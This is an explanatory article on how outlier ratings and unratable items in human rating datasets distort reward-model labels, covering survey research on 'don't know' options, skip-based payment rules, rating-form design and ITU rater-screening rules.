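# Outliers and unratable items in human rating datasets, and how they distort training

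## What outliers and unratable items are, and how ratings become training labels

AI developers collect large numbers of human judgements to train and test their systems. People score a chatbot's answer or pick the better of two. A person who does this is a rater (many papers write "annotator"), what they judge is an item, and their judgement is a rating. Developers compute a single value from the ratings of each item. This value, the label, is the model's target during training.

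An outlier is a rating that lies far from the others on the same item, and an unratable item is one that gives a careful rater no sound basis for any rating. Both can appear in a dataset as ordinary numbers. This raises the practical questions of how one outlier affects a label and the model that learns from it, and whether to remove an unratable item or keep it with a record that nobody could rate it.

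In the invented example below, five raters score four chatbot responses for helpfulness, from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent). The spread is the highest rating minus the lowest.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to boil an egg | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 1 |
| What causes the tides | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.6 | 4 |
| A long answer to a short question about necklaces | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 4 |
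| A summary of an attachment that the raters never received | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 1 |

The egg response is a normal item, on which careful people differ by a point. Rater 5's score of 1 on the tides response is an outlier rating, meaning it is far from the other ratings of the same item. The score alone isn't enough to explain why. Rater 5 may have clicked the wrong button, or may have spotted a factual error that the other four missed, in which case the outlier is the best rating in the row.

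An outlier rater is a person whose ratings differ from other people's across many items, so one row is not enough to identify one. Rater 5 agreed with the others about the egg and with the majority about the necklaces. If Rater 5 had given a 1 to forty responses that everyone else liked, it would be natural to suspect that they had reversed the scale.

The necklace response is a hard item, meaning that raters can judge it but careful ones often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar real example, in which raters disagreed over length. The prompt was "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", and one answer had 356 words and the other 53. Such disagreement is common and mostly reflects taste or an unclear prompt rather than carelessness.

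Nobody can judge the last response. The raters did not receive the attachment, so they cannot tell whether the summary is accurate, and they do not know whether the chatbot received it either. That makes it an unratable item. They had to enter something, and most chose the middle of the scale. As a result the row has the same spread as the egg row. A team that sorted its data by spread to look for trouble would pull out the tides and the necklaces and pass the summary as clean. (Other raters might have scattered their guesses from 1 to 5. An unratable item can produce either pattern.)

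Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, draw similar lines after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers with experience of rating projects. They trace bad ratings to five sources:

- error, where the rater did not follow the instructions;
- ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the answer;
- impossibility, where the data hold too little information to settle it;
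- subjectivity, where the answer depends on the rater's values or beliefs;
- identity, where the wrong kind of rater answered, such as an AI system asked for human preferences.

The impossibility class is the closest match to unratable items, but it is narrower because it excludes cases where the rater lacks the knowledge to judge. An older scheme by Sandri and colleagues, summarised in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), also has a separate class for missing information, alongside sloppy work, ambiguity and subjectivity.

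The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Retraining may correct Rater 5's misreading of the scale, but it will not supply the missing attachment. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all low agreement as rater error, rejected the work of large numbers of raters, and declined to pay them. If the instructions or the data were at fault, the next raters would have had the same problem.

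### Causes of unratability

Missing context is the simplest cause. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a text containing a reclaimed slur, a term of abuse that its targets now use themselves. Whether the text is hate speech depends on who wrote it, but the rater sees only the words. Sometimes a little more information makes an item ratable. If the raters in the table learned that the chatbot had never received the attachment, they could conclude that it had made up the summary and justifiably rate the summary 1.

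A team can also damage an item while preparing it for rating. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed wanted raters to judge the clarity of websites' terms of service, and copied the pages automatically. Removing the HTML risked losing the bold type, font sizes and colours that help make such a page clear, but leaving it in risked making the text hard to read. Either way, raters might be judging something other than the page a customer sees.

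Then there is lack of expertise. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, told their general raters to flag and skip any task that called for understanding non-trivial code, such as finding a bug in a C++ program. A separate pool of raters with software engineering experience handled the coding tasks. The same program is therefore unratable for one person and routine for another, so a claim that an item is unratable needs to say for whom. (A skipped item is not always an unratable one, either. The same guidelines told raters to skip tasks containing personal data or requests for unsafe content, which a rater could often judge perfectly well.)

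Whether a comparison is rejected as unratable can depend heavily on who rates it. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) built a multilingual dataset to test AI judges. They mostly chose instructions that people could assess without specialist knowledge, but raters still rejected 245 of the 2,450 comparisons. Subtracting the comparisons that remain from those prepared gives 8 rejections out of 1,250 in English, 26 out of 200 in Norwegian, 97 out of 200 in French, 114 out of 200 in Spanish, and none in Hindi, Urdu or Yoruba. The instructions in the six languages other than English were translations of the same twenty originals. The responses differed, so the Spanish ones may have been harder to compare, but the gap between 57% in Spanish and zero in three other languages is probably due more to differences in how raters and reviewers applied the rules.

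*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) let raters choose "Neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. The difficulty comes from having to compare the responses, because a rater who scored them separately could easily give each the lowest mark.

The last cause is a question on which the rater has no view. People who hold no opinion give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers have studied such answers, which they call "non-attitudes", since the 1960s. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations rated out of 100. One rater saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" followed by a polite offer of help, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Any one of these scores would have passed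 as an ordinary rating. The paper classes as non-attitudes 25 of 44 cases in which a rater changed the score of an identical exchange by at least 15 points. That share does not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers picked the cases for their inconsistency. Inattention would also explain some of the cases, although the paper reports that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks.

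Some projects tell raters not to guess. Under the guidelines in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), raters should flag an item for clarification if context is missing or the evidence does not support a reproducible yes-or-no decision. Where raters cannot flag such items, their guesses enter the data and look like any other rating.

### From ratings to a label

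Raters usually either score a single response on a scale or compare two responses to the same prompt. NVIDIA's researchers collected both kinds of rating for the same material. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people scored each response on a five-point scale. The companion dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, contains comparisons rated from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero because the team wanted to discourage raters from staying neutral. This is close to a forced choice, a format in which raters must pick exactly one of the substantive options, but here they could also answer "Neither response is valid".

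The two formats mostly agree. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between the preferences and the differences in helpfulness scores. But among pairs with equal scores, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so a comparison can pick up differences too small for a five-step scale to record. Unlike a score, though, a comparison does not show whether either response was any good.

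Next, several ratings have to be combined into one label. The obvious method is to take the mean. For the tides response, the mean is 3.6, but it would be 4.25 without Rater 5, so one rating lowers the label by 0.65 points. A majority vote gives 4 and discards Rater 5's rating. For the necklaces, the mean is 3.4, a middling score that matches none of the five raters' views, while a majority vote gives 5 and discards the ratings of the two people who disliked the answer. Robust averages, such as the median, limit the influence of any one rating.

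Real projects often discard ratings before averaging them. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues collected up to five ratings per item, kept the three in closest agreement, and removed the item if those three helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. Applied to the invented table, that rule leaves 4, 4, 4 for both the egg and the tides, 5, 5, 5 for the necklaces and 3, 3, 3 for the summary, so all four items show perfect agreement. The rule may well have corrected the tides label, but it has also hidden a real split of opinion and kept the unratable item.

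When raters compare responses, the result is usually a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same pair unless the dataset also keeps the individual votes or the strength of the preference.

Dataset builders commonly report agreement between raters as kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It equals the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 73% agreement between raters in one earlier project. If each of two options wins half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. For rating scales, a quadratic-weighted version counts a gap of four points as sixteen times as serious as a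 gap of one. By that measure, agreement on helpfulness in HelpSteer2 rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team gave clearer guidance and removed untrusted raters and stray ratings, and to 0.791 after it also dropped items with a large spread. Part of the rise comes from the filtering itself, since removing ratings that disagree necessarily raises agreement. Kappa also doesn't measure whether raters had grounds for their answers, so five people who all guess 3 count as agreeing perfectly.

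### What a reward model does with the labels

People cannot score every response a chatbot produces during training, so developers use human ratings to train a reward model that scores responses. They then use its scores to train the chatbot. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A typical reward model is a language model with an extra final layer, which lets it take a prompt and a response and output a single number.

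If the labels are scores, the reward model can learn by regression: training reduces the squared gap between its number and the label. Five separate ratings of the necklace response would pull it towards 3.4, their mean. If the labels are preference pairs, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred:

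P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two responses. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the difference is 2 and exp(−2) is about 0.135, so the probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + 0.135), or about 0.88. Chess ratings work in much the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. Shen and colleagues give the penalty for each pair as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the chosen response. In this example, the penalty is 0.13 if A is labeled the winner and 2.13 if B is. A mistaken label therefore has the most effect when the model was confident and right, and enough such labels can distort what it learns.

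The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same probability as scores of −7 and −9, and any two equal scores give one half. A probability of one half can therefore mean that both responses are excellent, that both are useless, or that raters split evenly between them. The formula has no separate value for a pair that nobody could compare.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to video games and simulated robots. Raters watched two clips, each a second or two long, and could prefer one, call them equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. To allow for mistakes, the team assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability of any choice at 5% or above, which caps the penalty for an outlier. An "equally good" answer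 counted as half a win for each clip, and the team left out pairs that a rater was unable to compare. In 2025 the HelpSteer3-Preference team used a stricter rule, removing the whole comparison if any rater answered "Neither response is valid".

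## Giving raters a way to say that an item cannot be rated

The answer options determine what raters can report. Suppose five raters are asked to compare two summaries of an attachment that nobody sent them. Depending on the options, the dataset will contain five guesses, five ties, five blanks or five notes about a missing file, and the team can rarely recover one of these from another later.

| Format | What it records | What it loses |
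|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which response the rater leans towards, however slightly | Whether the rater had any grounds for choosing |
| Midpoint or tie | That the rater reports no difference | Slight leanings, and whether the rater compared the responses or gave up |
| "Skip" | That the rater declined | The reason, which could be a missing file, distaste or haste |
| "Unsure" | That the rater tried and did not reach an answer | Any leaning, and whether the trouble lay with the item or the rater |
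| "Neither is valid", with a stated reason | That both responses fail, and how | Which response is less bad |
| Response set | Every option the rater considers reasonable | Which option the rater would pick if they had to |

The argument for forced choice is that raters who can decline to choose will overlook small differences, such as those NVIDIA's raters found between responses with equal scores. These differences matter for training because two answers from the same good chatbot tend to be close in quality.

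Forced choice, though, produces a result even when a pair cannot be rated. If three raters each choose at random, one response always wins, and the vote is unanimous one time in four. With five raters, the vote is 5–0 or 4–1 three times in eight. Keeping only the pairs with a clear majority will therefore remove only some of the guesses.

A midpoint removes the pressure to guess, but raters who have made no judgement tend to choose it. Their 3s look the same as those of raters who read a response carefully and found it mediocre. NVIDIA's raters could choose "Neither is valid", which has a clearer meaning because a rater normally has to judge both responses to reject them.

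A response set, which lets a rater select more than one score, helps when the rater has narrowed the answer down but not to one option. Someone torn between 4 and 5 can record both. An ordinary form would make them pick one, which might create an apparent disagreement with another rater who was torn between the same two scores. Raters still need a "cannot rate" option, because someone who selects all five scores might mean that every score is defensible, or might have no idea.

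### Separating a tie from "can't tell"

Christiano and colleagues gave their raters four keys for comparing clips of video games and simulated robots. The left and right arrows chose a clip, the up arrow recorded a tie, and the down arrow recorded "can't tell". The instructions reserved the tie for clips that looked about the same, and "can't tell" for clips that a rater did not understand or found hard to evaluate.

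In one task, a simulated machine had to keep a pendulum pointing upwards. The instructions warned raters to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells" in which it was off the side of the screen. Two fallen pendulums are equally bad, and a rater can see that they are. A pendulum off the screen might be upright or might not. (If the rater could see one pendulum and it had not fallen, that clip won.)

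A tie counted as half a win for each clip, so its penalty is the average of the penalties for the two possible winners. If the reward model scores the clips 3 and 1, those penalties are 0.13 and 2.13, and the penalty for a tie is 1.13. If it scores them equally, the penalty for a tie is 0.69, the minimum. (These figures leave out the team's allowance for random answers.) Training on a tie therefore pulls the two scores together, which is right for two fallen pendulums. If the form had made raters call the off-screen pairs ties, training would have pulled the score of an unseen pendulum towards the other clip's score.

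The team also ran experiments with a simulated rater that compared true game scores. It often returned a tie because neither clip contained any points. The researchers report that ties still carry significant information if they are not too common.

Leaving out the "can't tell" pairs also discarded information that might have been useful. When trained on human ratings, the AI player never learned to beat the first level of the game Qbert, and the researchers suspected that short clips of that game confuse people. Counting the "can't tell" answers for each game would have been an easy way to check this, but the training database doesn't include those pairs.

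The team also took several steps to make the clips ratable. It asked raters to play each game for five minutes before they started. It also told them how to handle some puzzling cases. For example, if a clip began after the player's character had died, raters should treat it as average play. Longer clips of the games were often easier to compare because they gave more context. The instructions for the games asked raters to keep "can't tell" to a minimum unless they were truly confused. This was a compromise between forcing a choice and freely allowing "can't tell", and it worked only to the extent that raters agreed on what "truly confused" meant.

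### What a "don't know" option removes

The main worry about such options is that people with real views will use them to save effort. Survey researchers have argued over this for decades.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that on several issues, people asked again months later gave essentially random answers, which suggested that many of the answers were "non-attitudes", given by people who had no real opinion. On this view, a "don't know" option improves the data because it lets people without an opinion say so.

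The opposing view is that the option encourages satisficing, which means giving an easy answer instead of working out one's real opinion. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of “No Opinion” Response Options on Data Quality*, examined the two views with nine experiments in three household surveys. The least educated respondents and those who could answer in secret were the most likely to choose the option. The result for education fits both views, since less educated people might have fewer opinions or might find the questions more work. But offering the option also reduced the number of answers without improving their quality, and many survey organisations now leave it out.

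Those interviews took place face to face or by telephone around 1990. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) studied the same question with an online experiment, which is closer to how most raters work. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed each of eight policies, and showed a random half a "don't know" option below the other two. They told everyone beforehand that they could leave questions blank. Respondents also rated how sure they were of each answer and finished with a five-question test of political knowledge.

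Respondents left only 10 of 19,240 questions unanswered when they had no "don't know" option, but declined to give an opinion on 2,868 of 19,240 (15%) when they had one. The share was between about 6% and 13% on most issues, but 20% on capital gains tax and 38.5% on the estate tax. The 10 unanswered questions suggest that raters who are allowed to skip items but aren't told so will skip almost none.

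Later in the survey, the researchers repeated three of the questions with the "don't know" option switched. One respondent, who had first answered "don't know" about the estate tax and now had to choose a side, wrote that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

It is harder to establish whose answers the option removed. If people without opinions guess, they should split roughly evenly and pull the result towards 50–50, so letting them decline should move it away from the middle. The average shift across all eight questions was only 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The shift was larger among respondents who got at most one of the knowledge questions right. They split almost evenly on the estate tax without the option, but with it only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax, a shift of 10 points. Their answers shifted by between 5 and 7 points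 on abortion, an infrastructure bill and transgender military service, although the last shift is statistically weak. They showed no clear shift away from the middle on the other four issues.

The best-informed respondents also chose "don't know", on about 10% of questions, and the balance of their opinions hardly changed. This fits satisficing. Some of those who declined to answer probably held much the same views as the others and chose "don't know" to save effort. Respondents who did answer were more confident when "don't know" was available, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax, as one would expect if the least confident had declined to answer.

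Both sides of the old argument therefore seem to be partly right, and which is more right depends on how much people know about the subject. This favours giving chatbot raters a visible "cannot rate" option, especially for specialist or unfamiliar items, and checking how often they use it on easy ones. Survey results will not carry over exactly. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract political question, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Judging whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral is more like answering a survey question.

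People may also decline to answer to hide a view. Elkjær and Wlezien cite research by the political scientist Adam Berinsky, who found that a "don't know" option biased results on racial integration because it let people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers. Raters of offensive material might well use such an option the same way.

### Paying raters to skip

Crowdsourcing platforms typically pay for each completed task, so a worker who guesses earns as much as one who knows the answer. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes a payment rule that makes it worthwhile for workers to skip questions they are unsure about.

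To apply the rule, the team mixes a few gold questions, whose answers it already knows, into each task without telling the worker which they are. It also chooses a confidence threshold, T, above which it wants the worker to answer. Each gold question scores 1/T for a correct answer, 1 for a skip and 0 for a wrong answer. The payment is the product of these scores, scaled so that a worker who answers every gold question correctly earns the maximum.

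In the paper's example, T is one half, there are three gold questions and the maximum reward is 80 cents. The reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct gold answer, but a single wrong one reduces it to zero. A worker who is certain of two gold questions and unsure of the third earns 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 cents by skipping the third. Answering it pays 80 cents if right and nothing if wrong. At 70% confidence, the expected payment for answering is 0.7 × 80 = 56 cents, so the worker does better to answer. At 40%, it is 32 cents, so skipping is better. The two choices pay the same at 50%, which is the threshold. Since the worker doesn't know which questions are gold, the same reasoning applies to all of them.

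When raters choose between two responses, the threshold has to be above 50% to have any effect, because a rater's confidence in the likelier option never falls below that. At 75%, with the same maximum and three gold questions, the reward would start at 33.75 cents and grow by a third with each correct answer. A worker who skipped every question would receive 33.75 cents, compared with an average of 10 cents for one who answered at random.

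Shah and Zhou prove that paying someone to skip everything is unavoidable, because a worker who knows none of the answers needs a reason to admit it. They also prove that their rule is the only one that rewards honest skipping and pays the minimum to a worker who gets every attempted gold question wrong. A simpler rule, which adds up points instead of multiplying them, also rewards honest skipping, but in the 75% example it would pay 60 cents for skipping everything and an average of 40 cents for guessing.

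The researchers tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with nine tasks that included labelling images and recognising speech. Each task had three versions:

- no skip option and a fixed payment for each correct answer;
- a skip option and the new payment rule;
- a skip option, a choice of confidence levels and a matching payment rule.

Thirty-five workers completed each version of each task, for a total of 945 completions. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and the total cost was similar or lower in most cases. Skipping leaves fewer answers to combine, so the researchers also took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. The skip version produced fewer wrong labels in most cases, and in many of them cut the error rate by half or more.

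These results are encouraging, but the experiment introduced the skip option and the new payment rule together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Shah and Zhou call the experiment preliminary because workers who spend a few minutes on a task for a few cents cannot be expected to fully understand the rule. They also note that skipping is related to a question's difficulty, so the remaining answers are not a random sample.

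The larger obstacle for preference data is that the rule needs questions with one correct answer, and matters of taste have none. A team could partly solve this by planting items that cannot be rated, such as a summary of an attachment withheld from raters, and counting any rating of them as wrong. That would reward raters for recognising missing information, but it would not help with pairs of responses that are close in quality.

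### Written criteria for "unsure"

Raters also need to know how much doubt justifies declining. Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *URDUMMLU*, give a good model. They built a test of AI systems' knowledge from multiple-choice questions in Urdu. Of these, 17,565 came from exam material without answer keys, so the team assigned each one to two raters who knew the subject. Raters could look up facts online and aimed to spend 15 to 30 seconds on a question. The guidelines told them to choose "unsure / skip" instead of guessing in any of three cases:

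- about a minute of searching had not settled the answer;
- two or more options still looked equally plausible after checking;
- the question called for specialist knowledge that the rater could not quickly acquire, such as obscure regional history.

Each criterion describes something a rater can check. An instruction to skip an item "if you are not confident" would let cautious and bold raters set different thresholds.

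Raters used a separate flag when the question itself was faulty because it had several correct options or none, ambiguous wording, a missing diagram, or content that did not belong in the test. They had to add a short note explaining the problem, and they could flag a question whether or not they had answered it. They corrected simple typing errors themselves. Before the work began, the team demonstrated each kind of flag on real questions in a live session.

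The team kept 14,459 questions on which both raters gave the same answer without a flag or an "unsure". It removed 1,611 because the raters disagreed, 1,247 because of a flag, 243 because of an "unsure", and 5 because only one rater had answered. Questions with both a flag and an "unsure" counted as flagged, so raters chose "unsure" on more than 243 questions. In one such case, the scanning software had stripped the superscripts from a physics question, which made every option wrong. Even so, the team removed only 1.4% of the questions for "unsure" alone, so these raters do not seem to have used the option to avoid effort. They had relevant knowledge and could search for answers, which raters elsewhere may not be able to do.

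Tabassum and colleagues also counted an answer as "unsure" only if the rater deliberately clicked that option, and they handled blanks under their rule for incomplete work. The distinction is lost if a database stores both as an empty cell.

A single "unsure" button covered all three criteria, so the team could not tell why a rater had chosen it without asking someone the question again. A specialist might have answered the questions that needed more knowledge, and a response set would have shown which two options a rater could not decide between.

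### A question layout that records the reason

A form for comparing two responses can combine the useful parts of these designs in four steps.

1. Ask which response is better. Offer "about equal" on the scale, and put a visible "I cannot judge this pair" button beside it.
2. If the rater chooses "about equal", ask whether they lean either way, and store the answer separately. This keeps the small differences that forced choice is meant to capture.
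3. If the rater chooses "I cannot judge this pair", ask for the main reason from a short list, with room for a note.
4. Ask separately whether each response is acceptable. Raters can then report that both are bad without having to call them incomparable.

The list of reasons should separate problems that have different remedies:

| Reason shown to the rater | Example | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
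| Something I need is missing | The attachment did not arrive | Supply it and ask again |
| The item is damaged | A formula has lost its superscripts | Repair it and ask again |
| I lack the knowledge | The answer depends on a bug in a C++ program | Send it to a specialist |
| The instructions do not settle it | One response is fuller and the other is shorter | Clarify the instructions |
| I have no view | Two polite replies to "Hello" | Store "no view", and do not convert it into a tie |
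| I would rather not rate this | The text contains someone's personal data | Offer it to another rater, or remove it |

The guidelines should state a time limit and give examples for each reason, as the Urdu project did. The database should store each reason as its own value, separate from blanks and ties. Raters should earn as much for giving a reason as for giving a rating, or guessing will pay better. Choosing a reason should take no more than a click, and the note should be optional in obvious cases. Christiano and colleagues' raters averaged three to five seconds per comparison, and at that pace even a short compulsory explanation would make guessing quicker.

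A small pilot is worth running first. The team can mix ordinary pairs with pairs from which it has removed something essential, and show the "I cannot judge this pair" button to a random half of the raters. If raters often press it on the ordinary pairs, some are probably using it to save effort. The raters without the button have to rate the incomplete pairs anyway, so their ratings of those pairs give an idea of how guesses would look in the finished data.

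## Finding out why a rating is odd: the rater, the item or a real disagreement

A good answer form catches many unratable items, but odd ratings will still turn up, like Rater 5's score of 1 for the tides response. A team can investigate them in five steps, and should check the item first. A faulty item can make careful raters look careless, so a team that screens its raters first may remove the people who noticed the fault.

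| Step | Statistic | Usual threshold | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the item | Number of raters who reported a problem | None, but one credible report is reason enough to look | Missing a fault that only the raters could see |
| Look at the shape of its ratings | Spread and kurtosis | Spread above 2 on a five-point scale, or kurtosis below 2 | Mistaking a chance agreement for a consensus |
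| Compare the rater with others | Correlation with the mean scores, or a count of extreme ratings | Correlation below 0.7 to 0.85, or extreme ratings on more than 5% of items | Removing people with unusual but steady tastes |
| Repeat some items | Gap between a rater's two answers | More than 15 points out of 100 | Passing people who misread the task the same way each time |
| Ask for reasons | Share of reasons that someone can verify | None | Believing reasons that people made up afterwards |

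### The item and the shape of its ratings

Whoever checks the item should open it on the kind of screen the rater used, because the stored copy may be complete even if the rater saw something else. *Large-Scale Study of Perceptual Video Quality* (2018) describes a test in which some videos stalled during playback. The researchers excluded the ratings of stalled videos from their rater screening and consistency checks because those ratings were not comparable with the rest. Without a record of the stalls, a low score for a stalled video would have looked like an outlier.

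If the item is sound, the next step is to check the pattern of its ratings. Their spread alone doesn't show whether one person disagreed or half the panel did, but kurtosis helps distinguish the two. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the ratings' distances from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance. It is about 3 for a bell curve and falls to 1 when ratings split evenly between two scores.

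In the invented table, the necklaces have a kurtosis of 1.17, which shows that the raters split into two camps. The tides have 2.93 and the egg 3.25, so with five ratings kurtosis barely separates a lone outlier from ordinary variation, and the spread works better. The unratable summary also has 3.25, so neither kurtosis nor the spread identifies it.

Small panels can also miss real disagreement. If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, five raters chosen at random will be unanimous about a third of the time.

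Zhang and colleagues studied why raters split this way in two sets of preference pairs: MultiPref, in which four people compared each pair, and HelpSteer2, including the items its builders had dropped because raters disagreed. They called a pair "diverging" if raters favoured different responses, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

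| Source of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | A request to pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Length | The two necklace answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Headings or a list for a comparison of hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A plain or a technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
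| Refusal for safety | A question about physically disciplining pets | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A garbled sum that one response declined to work out | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | Ideas for a game about overthrowing a government | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | A loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | Two wrong answers to a question about algorithms | 14% | 24% |

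Length is the most common cause of splits in both datasets. A minority come from errors in the responses that some raters missed or took less seriously. Based on these figures, a team that discards every split as noise will mostly be discarding real differences in raters' taste.

However, the figures probably overstate the role of taste. The researchers assigned causes after the ratings had been made, and the scheme has no category for careless rating. Because two responses nearly always differ in length or format, a coder can find a plausible cause for a split even if one rater clicked at random. Three of the researchers also coded the same 50 pairs from each dataset, and their agreement on the full set of causes was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

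Reward models tested by Zhang and colleagues were little help in finding split items, because they did not score two responses almost equally when raters were divided. These were Bradley–Terry models built on Llama 3, a 2024 language model. After training on MultiPref's majority labels, the model gave the higher-scoring response an average probability of 0.79 on pairs where raters agreed and 0.80 on pairs where they diverged. The average was 0.82 on pairs where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. On HelpSteer2 it was only slightly lower for split pairs, at 0.72 against 0.75. Training on every rater's vote instead of the majority label lowered the MultiPref averages, but they remained almost the same for both kinds of pair (0.67 and 0.66).

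The researchers also compared pairs of responses that split the raters with pairs the raters agreed on, and measured how often the split pair had the narrower gap between its two scores. Guessing would identify the split pair half the time, and the Bradley–Terry models' score gaps did so 44% to 49% of the time. Models that predicted a range of ratings for each response were right more often, up to 65% of the time on HelpSteer2, but that is still too unreliable for sorting individual items. A team needs several ratings per item to find out whether raters are divided.

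### Comparing a rater with everyone else

Picture-quality researchers have long asked panels of people to score the same images and videos, and they have detailed rules for deciding whose scores to discard. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, sets out several in BT.500, its standard for such tests (ITU, 2023).

1. For each item, calculate the mean, the standard deviation and the kurtosis of the ratings.
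2. If the kurtosis is between 2 and 4, set limits two standard deviations above and below the mean. Otherwise, set them √20 (about 4.47) standard deviations away.
3. For each rater, count the ratings on or above the upper limit (P) and on or below the lower limit (Q).
4. Remove the rater if P + Q is more than 5% of their ratings and |P − Q| / (P + Q) is less than 0.3.

Suppose twelve people rate forty responses from 1 to 5. One response receives three 5s, four 4s, four 3s and a single 1. The mean is 3.67, the standard deviation 1.15 and the kurtosis 3.40, so the limits are 1.36 and 5.98. The 1 is below the lower limit and adds one to that rater's Q. (Nobody can be too high on this item, since the scale stops at 5.) After all forty responses, the counts for four of the raters might look like this:

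| Rater | Too high (P) | Too low (Q) | Share of 40 ratings | Imbalance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made one slip | 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 1.00 | Kept |
| Is harsh about everything | 0 | 9 | 22.5% | 1.00 | Kept |
| Clicks at random | 4 | 3 | 17.5% | 0.14 | Removed |
| Loves short answers and dislikes long ones | 4 | 3 | 17.5% | 0.14 | Removed |

The imbalance condition protects raters who are merely strict or generous. A harsh rater may well put the responses in the same order as everyone else, and a team can correct for the harshness. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (2020) gives the method from another ITU standard, P.913, which averages the gaps between the rater's ratings and the items' mean scores, then subtracts that average from each of the rater's ratings. If a rater scores items 0.8 points below their means on average, this adds 0.8 points to each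 of that rater's ratings.

The last two rows show the rule's weakness. The rater who prefers short answers has a clear and steady preference, but some of their ratings fall far above the mean and others far below it, just as a random clicker's do. Mistaking one for the other is likely in preference data, because length was the most common cause of disagreement in both of Zhang and colleagues' datasets.

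The rule can also miss obvious outliers. If eleven of the twelve raters give a response 4 and one gives it 1, the kurtosis is about 10, so the wider limits apply. But one rating among *n* can be at most (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations from the mean, which is 3.18 for twelve raters. This maximum doesn't reach the wider limit of 4.47 until there are 22 raters. ITU advises using the rule only for small panels of non-experts, for example fewer than 20 people, and in a panel of that size no rating can fall outside the wider limits. With five raters the maximum is 1.79, so no rating can reach even the two-standard-deviation limit. The rule is therefore useless for the typical preference dataset, which has three to five ratings per item.

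### How bad raters hide one another

In the example above, the rule caught a lone 1. Suppose one of the people who gave a 3 clicks 1 instead. The mean drops to 3.5 and the standard deviation rises to 1.38, which moves the lower limit to 0.74, below the bottom of the scale. The rule no longer flags either 1, because the two bad ratings together lower the mean and widen the range that the rule treats as normal.

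Measuring from the median helps. Here the median is 4, and the median distance from it is 1, or 1.48 after the usual scaling to match a standard deviation. A cutoff two scaled distances below the median is 1.03, which flags both ratings of 1. This works as long as the bad raters are well short of a majority.

Another remedy is to remove the worst rater, recalculate the means and check the remaining raters again. The ITU forbids this for the counting rule, which a team may apply only once per experiment, but a different rule in its P.910 standard works this way. That rule correlates each rater's scores with the mean scores, removes the rater with the lowest correlation if it is below 0.75, and repeats until no rater is below 0.75.

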